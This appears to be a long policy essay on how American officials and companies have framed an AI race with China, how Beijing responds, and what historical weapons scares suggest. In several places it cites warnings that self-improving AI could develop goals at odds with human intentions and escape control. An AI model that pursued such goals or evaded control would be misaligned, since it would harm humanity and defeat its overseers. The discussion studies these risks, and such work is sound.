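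## What Washington has said, and how Beijing has responded

Since 2017, American officials and executives have said that the United States must not lose an AI race to China. They have used this warning to argue for larger military budgets, for stopping chip sales to China, for resuming them, and for regulating AI less.

### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies and military contractors noticed at once, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as important as the space race.

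When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, he told them that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the armed forces.

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise it, warned in 2021 that America was badly prepared and that China's progress "should concern all Americans". Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, later a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, and many of its members came from the technology industry. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial developers. They also wanted tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's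 annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

The commission was mostly concerned with ordinary AI in weapons, intelligence and industry. Fear of a Chinese AGI became more important under President Biden. In October 2022 his administration stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Officials said publicly that China could use the chips to develop weapons and monitor its population. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

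The technology analyst Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the controls also came from a fear that China would gain a strategic advantage by reaching AGI first. Some of the people behind them had thought about such dangers for years. Jason Matheny, for example, had researched threats to human survival at Oxford before he served on Schmidt's commission. But an official who expected AI only to improve missiles and surveillance could have supported the same controls, so we can't infer from them how many officials believed in a race to AGI.

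In January 2025, at the end of Biden's term, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had held with his senior officials came back to China. The officials had other worries about AI, but said in private that they had calculated every move to stop China from beating the United States to it.

### From a Manhattan Project to global dominance

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a new Manhattan Project with AGI itself as the goal, a proposal that Rendall and colleagues quote. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the industry priority for scarce supplies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared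 with the Manhattan Project, is perhaps the nearest thing to such a programme, but its stated purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI.

Trump had already begun using the race as an argument against regulation. On his first day back in office he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report their safety tests. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited the release as proof that Trump had been right. In July 2025 the administration published an AI Action Plan, which begins "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance", as quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*. In the plan, the administration used the race to justify cutting regulation, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially for the armed forces.

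Several of these officials didn't expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks said America would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Losing, by that definition, would mean commercial defeat and perhaps some loss of influence, which is much milder than a permanent dictatorship. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues more broadly that none of the governments and companies competing for supremacy has a clear idea of what winning would mean.

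Biden's officials had withheld chips from China to win the race, and this change of definition helped persuade Trump's officials to sell them with the same aim. America shouldn't sell its rival any good chips if the first AGI will decide who rules the world. But if winning means market share, Chinese companies are potential customers, and refusing to sell to them helps Huawei. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that the Commerce Department blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, personally persuaded Trump to allow them. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American designs.

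Others in the administration did describe a catastrophe. Vice President JD Vance said that if America paused to work on safety, its people might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to add AI to various military systems. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI pursues the goals people intended. A government deciding whether to race has to compare these risks, but Hegseth gave no estimate of either.

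In Congress, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued in 2025 that America would lose to China without it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, objects that this is a bad trade even for someone who cares only about national security. He thinks AI spreads so fast that any lead from deregulation would disappear within months, while the loss of safeguards would be permanent. The House passed the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, although Democrats as well as Republicans feared China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had warned that if America fell behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere".

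### The replies to calls for a slowdown

When Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for slower AI development in September 2026, several leading Republicans replied by talking about China. On 13 September Trump said that the government could put guardrails on AI but that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. The next day he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and said only China was happy about it.

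CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that a group of Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards. Johnson answered that rushing rules into law would lose the race to China, "and that is a threat to every single American". The article also reports a similar reply from Senator Ted Cruz, who said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots".

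All three men were arguing against slowing down or regulating quickly, and in these remarks none of them explained what China would do if it won. Cruz acknowledged that the technology might be dangerous, but a killer robot that nobody can control wouldn't serve American interests, even if it were made in America. Trump's position is the hardest to interpret. That same Sunday he told reporters that Beijing had been "very fair with us" in recent years and that he and Xi Jinping would get along. He would probably sound more worried if he thought a Chinese victory would end American independence.

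### Who gains from the warning

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China. It follows the idea through advertisements, congressional testimony, company white papers and responses to government consultations, and looks at what each company was asking for at the time. It also traces political donations, research funding and the jobs officials held before entering government. One of the four also wrote the Transformer article, which is largely based on the paper.

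OpenAI's advice to the government on the AI Action Plan is one of their best examples. It mentions China more than 30 times and cites competition with China to support every proposal, from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules for training data. Some of these connections are plausible, but OpenAI probably decided what it wanted first, since it gave the same reason for everything.

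According to a New Yorker report that the article cites, OpenAI made a similar appeal in 2017, when Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Alexandr Wang was then the head of the AI company Scale AI, which received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. He told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". But less than two months later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote, warned that an American bid for sole control of superintelligence would invite sabotage. He may have changed his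 mind, or he may have wanted America to win a contest that stopped short of superintelligence.

Companies have also cited competition with China to oppose particular laws. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his main stated reason was that it covered only the largest models. Since then, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz have launched a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that, in its view, help China gain superiority in AI.

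This is good evidence that companies use the warning when it suits them, but weaker evidence that the warning changes policy, since California's governor had other reasons and the Senate rejected the ban on state laws almost unanimously. Anthropic and Nvidia both say their policies would help America beat China, yet Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips, while Nvidia, which wants to sell more of them to China, wants looser ones.

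### The case that the fear is sincere and well founded

A company may sincerely hold a belief that it profits from, and the Transformer article accepts that some people who talk about the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Matheny was studying threats to human survival long before anyone could make much money from AGI. Biden's officials emphasised China even more in background conversations than in public, which would be odd if they had only wanted a slogan. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, and one of its executives told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic could afford the loss, but accepting it is better evidence of sincerity than publishing an essay.

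There is also plenty of evidence that China is a serious competitor. The Chinese government has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) describes a congressional hearing in April 2026 on Chinese efforts to steal American AI, where the chairman called the smuggling of advanced chips "a pervasive threat". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that although China's models are behind, Americans can't dismiss its ambitions. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports Chan's view that China is "running several different AI races", and that the country that turns AI into broad economic and social gains will win. Chan recommends export controls, help with building data centres and support for open American models.

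*America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, from the policy institute R Street, argues that China's ability to export cheap technology makes a worldwide "techno-authoritarian" order far more likely unless America changes course. China wouldn't have to reach AGI first for this to happen.

This evidence supports the claim that China is a capable rival whose government would use AI in ways many Americans fear, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government is trying to build AGI before America does.

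### Is China racing to AGI?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China isn't racing the United States to AGI, although the two countries do compete over AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the argument briefly: a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy that puts long-term development first.

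The main evidence for this is the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, in which the State Council told ministries and local governments to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The policy sets adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, but doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine and electricity. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

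China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This may be a weaker promise than it sounds in English, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and "explore" doesn't commit the government to much.

The Chinese government's actions also don't look like a crash programme to build AGI. Transformer reports that Beijing hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state-led AGI project would need more than anything else. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington had agreed to sell. They cited security concerns and probably also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected the first AGI to determine the world's future would have let companies buy as many of those chips as they could.

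The AI Plus policy's omission of any plan to dominate the world proves little by itself, because a state with such a plan would be unlikely to announce it. The absence of a large project is better evidence that China has no such plan, because advanced chips are so scarce there that companies would notice if the state took a large share of them. A smaller secret project could still exist.

Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in their government's plans. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said in interviews that the company aims to build AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI only a starting point and said the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Zhipu's leaders have also said they want to build AGI.

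Chinese AI companies have less money than American ones, though the gap can change quickly. Transformer reported that Zhipu had raised roughly $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. By September 2026, Zhipu had raised $5 billion in a single round. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* reports that the company will spend about 60% of this, or around $3 billion, on its next models and a "fully self-training system".

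That article is mainly about *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a 17 September 2026 paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere. The researchers divide the path to self-improving AI into five stages. At first the AI only carries out improvements that engineers have designed. Later it chooses how to improve itself and works out what new information or experience it needs. In the last stage it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. Only improvements that pass to later models count as self-improvement, so a chatbot correcting one of its own answers doesn't qualify. The researchers expect faster progress in software than in robotics, ask for strict safety checks, and give no dates.

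This sounds like a plan for an intelligence explosion, but the authors present self-improvement as an advantage for companies that develop models, since it would save them time, labour and computing power. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called it "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but mostly not superintelligence. Wu is an exception in taking superintelligence seriously.

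Some Chinese researchers also doubt that China can reach AGI first. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said the main obstacles were China's chipmaking capacity, especially its lithography machines, and its software. He also said, according to ChinaTalk's translation of the discussion, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, that Chinese researchers are very good at improving methods that others have proved, but less willing to risk years on an idea that might fail. If he is right, China may be better at following an American AGI quickly than at building the first one.

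Whether China is "racing to AGI" therefore depends on whether one means its companies or its government. Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, with less money and fewer chips than their American competitors. The government wants to lead the world in AI and supports those companies, but there is little public evidence that it is trying to win a race to AGI in order to dominate other states. That should reassure Americans somewhat less than Ó hÉigeartaigh's title suggests, because if Zhipu or DeepSeek built AGI for commercial reasons, the Communist Party could take control of it within days.

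### How Beijing hears American warnings

Chinese officials and state media follow the American debate closely. In May 2026 the American magazine WIRED reported that a group linked to Brockman's political fund was offering influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, retold the story in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*. It described the videos, along with congressional hearings and what it called a "hysterical" assessment by American intelligence agencies, as an extension of official policy. People's Daily wants its readers to think badly of Washington, but in this case it had accurate material about the conduct of American companies.

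On 14 September China's Foreign Ministry responded to that month's calls for a slowdown by saying that "narratives of threat" only disrupted global AI governance. Amodei had asked companies to slow down in the same essay in which he urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing saw the idea of a slowdown as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance".

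Chinese officials could reach this conclusion without distorting Amodei's words, because his plan would have kept China behind. They had also heard almost the same phrase from Sullivan in 2022, three weeks before America cut off their supply of the best chips. Officials in Beijing might have had some sympathy for Amodei's warning about the technology, but he had attached it to a warning about China.

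American analysts are equally suspicious of Beijing. In July 2026 China founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai to promote AI governance. *China makes its latest play to become dominant player in AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) interprets this as a bid for power. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) takes a similar view of China's diplomacy at the United Nations.

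Some Chinese scholars think the Americans are deceiving themselves. In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay from September 2025, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often talks to Chinese officials, compares the American pursuit of AGI to a Daoist's search for immortality. Di thinks Americans fear that China will reach the "singularity" first and hope to win the whole contest by beating China to it. He sees China's approach as more practical. But he also wants China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, even at a loss. This would alarm an American worried about Chinese influence, though Di wants markets and not a decisive strategic advantage.

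By November 2026 official Chinese language had shifted. An article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expected, and could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan thinks this is the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Xi had warned in June about a "loss of control" of AI, but described nothing so extreme.

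The article's significance is unclear. Some Chinese readers take the journal's term to mean an "intelligence burst", a looser idea than an intelligence explosion, and the article may express only the journal's own view. It also doesn't call for slower development, and a leader who came to believe in an intelligence explosion might want AGI more.

### What the two governments recorded

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, and the two governments didn't always describe the results in the same way.

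| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trump said they had discussed guardrails. The White House didn't confirm a new dialogue. | The leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. |
| Washington, September | The countries will set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. | The countries will set up this channel. |
| Shenzhen, November | Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. | The official record is short and adds little detail. |

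The incident channel is the firmest result, because both governments announced it. It could be useful if one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other, since the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. The channel doesn't limit what either country may build.

The September meeting also led to a small disagreement over terminology. Trump, who had just renamed AI "super intelligence" in official American communications, said Xi seemed to like the new name. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports that China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. The ministry said only that China respected the American wording, and kept using "artificial intelligence" itself.

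The November claims are harder to assess. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded the agreement. An agreement about military decisions in general would go much further, but until Beijing confirms one, the claim is safer treated as Bessent's description of a conversation. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen also suggest that any limits would be narrow. Interfax-Ukraine reports that he admitted in a speech there that superintelligence had some bad elements that needed careful management, but rejected any "globalist" regulation that might restrain it.

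Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong thing to ask of China. She suggested starting with shared cybersecurity practices, efforts to keep AI from terrorists, and technical talks between lower-level officials. Sheehan suggests that each country could reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other did. Neither approach would stop a race, but the governments could begin either one without settling who was ahead.

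### What has changed China's behaviour

Since 2017, China has tried much harder to make its own chips, its companies have begun to work on AI that improves itself, and its official publications have started to discuss loss of control over AI. American speeches, export controls and technical progress could each have contributed to these changes.

China was already responding to technical progress with its 2017 plan, before Americans began talking about a race. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the best Chinese player, and the State Council published the plan two months later. The Obama administration had released a national strategy for AI research in October 2016, so American policy probably had some influence too.

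Export controls best explain China's effort to make its own chips. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but the controls gave its companies a reason to buy Chinese chips even when they were worse. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how the two governments talked about the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek used to train R1. American officials saw the chips as evidence that the controls were leaking and should be tightened. Chinese state media treated the model as proof that the blockade had failed and that sanctions only pushed Chinese companies to innovate. Each side could therefore take R1 as a reason to do more of what it was already doing.

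The controls seem to have made China more determined to be independent and, at least for now, slowed its progress at the frontier of AI. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told CNA that Chinese engineers are very good at getting performance out of scarce hardware, but that "those compute constraints do still bite". The claim that the controls helped China probably gives those engineers too much credit.

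Technical progress is the best explanation for the interest in self-improving AI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Anthropic thought its Mythos model was getting closer to improving itself, and that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap. Companies copy methods that seem to work, and they would want to save money on researchers and computing even if no politician had ever mentioned a race. The roadmap from ByteDance and Tsinghua appeared only five days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, so most of the work on it must have predated the essay.

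The *Qiushi* article also fits this explanation, because the danger it describes is an AI with the wrong goals, whoever builds it. If American threats had been the main influence, the article would probably have focused on American domination. But the idea of an intelligence explosion came to China from Western writers, so warnings about the technology may have had some effect even while Beijing was rejecting warnings about China.

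American speeches have had less effect on Chinese policy than export controls and new models. The Action Plan of July 2025 was Washington's clearest official statement that it was in a race for dominance, and a month later the State Council issued a national AI policy that didn't mention AGI. Chinese officials had probably drafted most of that policy beforehand, but they still haven't announced a crash programme over a year later. The judgement that speeches matter less could be wrong, because the Communist Party makes such decisions in secret and the speeches, controls and new models came at about the same time. A speech's effect is also hard to separate from that of the policy that follows it, as with Sullivan's 2022 speech and the export controls introduced soon after.

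The speeches seem to have done more damage to cooperation. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

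## What earlier weapons scares show

Unlike the present alarm over AI, earlier weapons scares are over, so historians can compare what governments feared with what the other side was building. Most of the cases below began with a warning about a rival. In 1945 and 1983 people also warned about the technology itself, because a nuclear war could ruin everyone.

### The British naval scare of 1909

In early 1909 the British Admiralty told the cabinet that Germany was secretly ordering dreadnoughts ahead of its published programme. These big-gun battleships had made older ones obsolete. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* (2010) re-examines the intelligence behind the panic. British planners had assumed Germany would have no more than 13 dreadnoughts, including battle cruisers, by spring 1912. They now expected 17 and thought 21 possible, while Britain would have 18.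 If Germany won control of the North Sea, it could invade Britain or starve it.

The Admiralty had several sources for this. The naval attaché in Berlin reported early orders. An informant in the arms industry said that Krupp, which made Germany's naval guns and much of its armour, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for half a year, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year. An Argentine commission that had toured Krupp's works said that about a hundred large naval guns were nearly finished.

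Part of the story was true. In March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, admitted that he had promised the contracts for two ships several months early. He said he did it to get a better price. But neither ship entered service early. Going by commissioning dates, Germany had nine dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service at the end of March 1912, and Britain had 15. Even the lower estimate of 13 had been too high, and Germany didn't reach that number until the autumn.

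Seligmann thinks the Admiralty went wrong because it knew a lot about Germany's excellent shipyards and gun factories but little about what slowed them down. One combine made almost all the armour plate and usually delivered it late, and the German navy kept changing its designs. A large ship therefore took 36 to 40 months to build, even if the yards could in theory have worked faster. Someone who judged China's AI by the size of its data centres could make a similar mistake.

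The alarm quickly changed British policy. Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908, and in 1909 it ordered eight. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had been determined to cut defence spending until he saw the intelligence. According to *Grave Situation*, a newspaper report of March 1909, his speech to Parliament shook many Labour members and supporters of disarmament who had meant to vote against the increase. Hansard (1910), the official record of Parliament, shows that a year later he asked for £40.6 million for the navy, about a quarter more than in 1908.

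Only three of the eight ships were ready by the end of March 1912. Without those three, Britain would still have had 12 to Germany's nine, a smaller lead than British governments were used to. The other five ships were in service well before war began in 1914.

It is less clear that the scare made Germany build faster. A 1908 law already provided for four large ships a year until 1911, and Germany kept to it. The public quarrel did strain relations, and people noticed at the time. In Hansard's *vote of censure*, a speaker who wanted more ships complained that the government's uncertain programme had made such "delicate and dangerous debates" necessary. Talks to limit the two navies failed in 1912, partly because Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in return, and Germany then passed another naval law. The International Churchill Society (2015) counts 29 British capital ships launched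 during the competition and 17 German ones.

Senior naval officers overestimated the danger, but there is good evidence that they were sincere. Seligmann finds that they said the same things in private letters as in public, and that the navy still described the early contracts as fact in its internal papers in 1913. Historians used to treat the scare as a fabrication. The chancellor, David Lloyd George, dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip", and one informant, H. H. Mulliner, managed an arms company that stood to profit from new orders. Seligmann shows that the Admiralty distrusted Mulliner for this reason and looked for confirmation elsewhere.

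They also knew how uncertain they were. Another debate in Hansard (1910) quotes McKenna's admission that "we do not know, as we thought we did", how fast Germany was building. After the Admiralty caught Tirpitz ordering ships early, it stopped believing his assurances about when they would be finished, though he turned out to be right.

### German rearmament in the 1930s

A generation later, Britain at first made the opposite mistake. In *The Ultimate Enemy* (1985), the historian Wesley Wark describes how British intelligence underestimated how fast Germany was rearming in the first years after Hitler took power. In 1934 a committee of senior officials named Germany as Britain's "ultimate potential enemy" and proposed a five-year programme to repair the armed forces. The cabinet cut the proposed spending by roughly a third, with the largest cut falling on the army.

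In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, speaking for the government, told Parliament that Germany's air strength was less than half of Britain's in Europe. In March 1935 Hitler told British ministers that he had already reached parity. He was boasting, but German production was growing much faster than London had expected. In May Baldwin admitted that his estimate of the future had been "completely wrong".

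Wark finds that after 1936 British officials made the opposite error, crediting Germany with an air force that could deliver a knockout blow against London. Richard Titmuss reports in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), an official history, that planners in 1937 expected bombing to kill 600,000 people in the first 60 days of a war. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War. In 1938 the German air force was designed mainly to support the army and could not have bombed London heavily from bases in Germany.

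Because Britain was not alarmed enough in 1934, it started rearming late and its army stayed small. Exaggerated fear of bombing helped persuade Neville Chamberlain to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in September 1938, which strengthened Hitler. But the same fear made Britain invest in the radar and fighters that helped stop him in 1940.

Historians agree that Hitler meant to expand and that British governments were slow to see it, but they disagree about whether Chamberlain had better choices. R. A. C. Parker argues in *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993) that he did, and that a firm alliance with France and others might have deterred Hitler. In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008), Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue that British leaders understood the danger and made concessions to gain time to rearm. On either account, Britain faced an aggressor, as in the deterrence model,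 and milder warnings would not have made it safer.

### The German atomic bomb

Two German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The following summer Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned that the discovery might lead to extremely powerful bombs. It noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project had fled Hitler, and they feared that their former colleagues had a head start.

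Germany had a small uranium project. According to Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), the German army concluded in early 1942 that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war. Research continued on a modest scale, and the Germans never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The Manhattan Project expanded that year and employed more than 120,000 people at its peak.

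The Americans did not learn that Germany was far from building a bomb until November 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos captured the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later recalled telling an officer how wonderful it was that America would not have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if America had such a weapon, it would use it.

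One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because there was no German bomb to deter, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States was still fighting Japan, and a committee overseeing the project had discussed the Japanese fleet as a first target in May 1943. The government had spent nearly $2 billion on the project by the end of the war, and General Groves, who ran it, expected Congress to ask what the money had bought. Many scientists also wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the bomb in July and used it in August.

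Historians broadly agree that the German threat was much smaller than the Allies feared, but they still argue about why. In *Heisenberg's War* (1993), Thomas Powers suggests that Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known physicist, deliberately held the project back. Walker and most other specialists doubt this. Historians also disagree about what kept the American project going. Gar Alperovitz, in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), emphasised the wish to impress the Soviet Union. Barton Bernstein, in a 1975 article on Roosevelt and Truman, thought that Truman had inherited an assumption that the bomb would be used and saw no strong reason to question it, and that power over the Soviets was a bonus.

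The Allies' fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first was reasonable given what they knew in 1942, since underestimating Hitler would have been terrible. But by the time the fear faded, the Manhattan Project had other purposes and many people's work depended on it. An American crash programme for AGI might also continue after its founders learned that China wasn't racing.

### Why fear of the bomb did not bring international control

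Some of the same scientists now warned that the technology would lead to an arms race that left every country less safe, and they were taken seriously. GovAI's *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which reviews the years from 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for controlling a technology can get broad support. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants, so that no country could secretly make bombs.

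Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. It added punishments that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks first, then setting up controls later. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and the talks eventually petered out.

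The order of steps mattered because of the commitment problem. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to admit inspectors and give up their project while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs and then hoped that Stalin would admit the inspectors.

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), the political scientist Matthew Rendall considers why the warnings failed. He summarises his argument in a forum post, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. Macrosecuritisation means treating something as a threat to the existence of all humanity, rather than of one nation, that calls for extraordinary measures. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's existence or called for such measures. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control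 or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their armed forces and alliances around nuclear weapons, and getting rid of them had become difficult and expensive. Rendall calls this an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone is sure it needs controlling.

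Rendall's second reason is that people think nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but far worse when deterrence fails. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. A president serving four years faces a risk of about 4%, which may seem acceptable in exchange for peace. Over a century the risk is 63%. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the danger on to later ones, so each can find a reason to keep the weapons. Rendall adds that many Americans and Russians have told pollsters they thought nuclear war might well kill them, but most didn't list it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as distant or beyond their control.

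*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* gives a different explanation, based on the system of sovereign states. Anyone who takes a threat to all humanity seriously ends up proposing to change that system, but the people who govern states are reluctant to change it. During the 1940s talks on controlling the atomic bomb, policymakers came to regard it as something humanity could live with indefinitely.

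These accounts are compatible, but neither shows that a more persuasive warning would have worked. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway concludes that Stalin wanted his own bomb and that no American offer was likely to change his mind. Stalin had ordered a crash programme within two weeks of Hiroshima. If he feared American power more than nuclear war, winning over Truman would not have been enough. Some historians also doubt that Baruch's terms were a serious offer.

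Rendall thinks AI could follow the same path. He suspects that keeping superintelligence safe may be a long and messy job, though many people expect the danger to pass once somebody has made it safe. The risk might then look small at every step, as it did with nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues also worry that early success in controlling AGI would make governments complacent. But in 1945 the bomb's power was obvious to anyone who saw a photograph of Hiroshima, while governments today are arguing about a superintelligence that doesn't exist. That makes it harder for them to agree on the danger, but it also means that nobody yet has a stockpile to give up.

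### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground.

The declassified National Intelligence Estimates, in which American agencies pooled their views, show how the forecasts changed.

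| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 500 in 1961, or at the latest in 1962 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961: 200 (Air Force), 150 (CIA), 50 (Army and Navy) |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

Even the last estimate was too high. The true number seems to have been about four, while the United States had several dozen. The Soviets had found their first missile too large and clumsy to deploy widely and were waiting for a better one. American analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could make and assumed it would make that many, much as the Admiralty had done with German ships. The Air Force, which would operate most new American missiles, gave the highest forecast.

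President Eisenhower suspected that the missile gap was imaginary. U-2 spy planes had found few signs of deployed Soviet missiles, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and he didn't want to discuss the flights in public. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In 1961, within months of his taking office, photographs from the first spy satellites showed that the gap did not exist.

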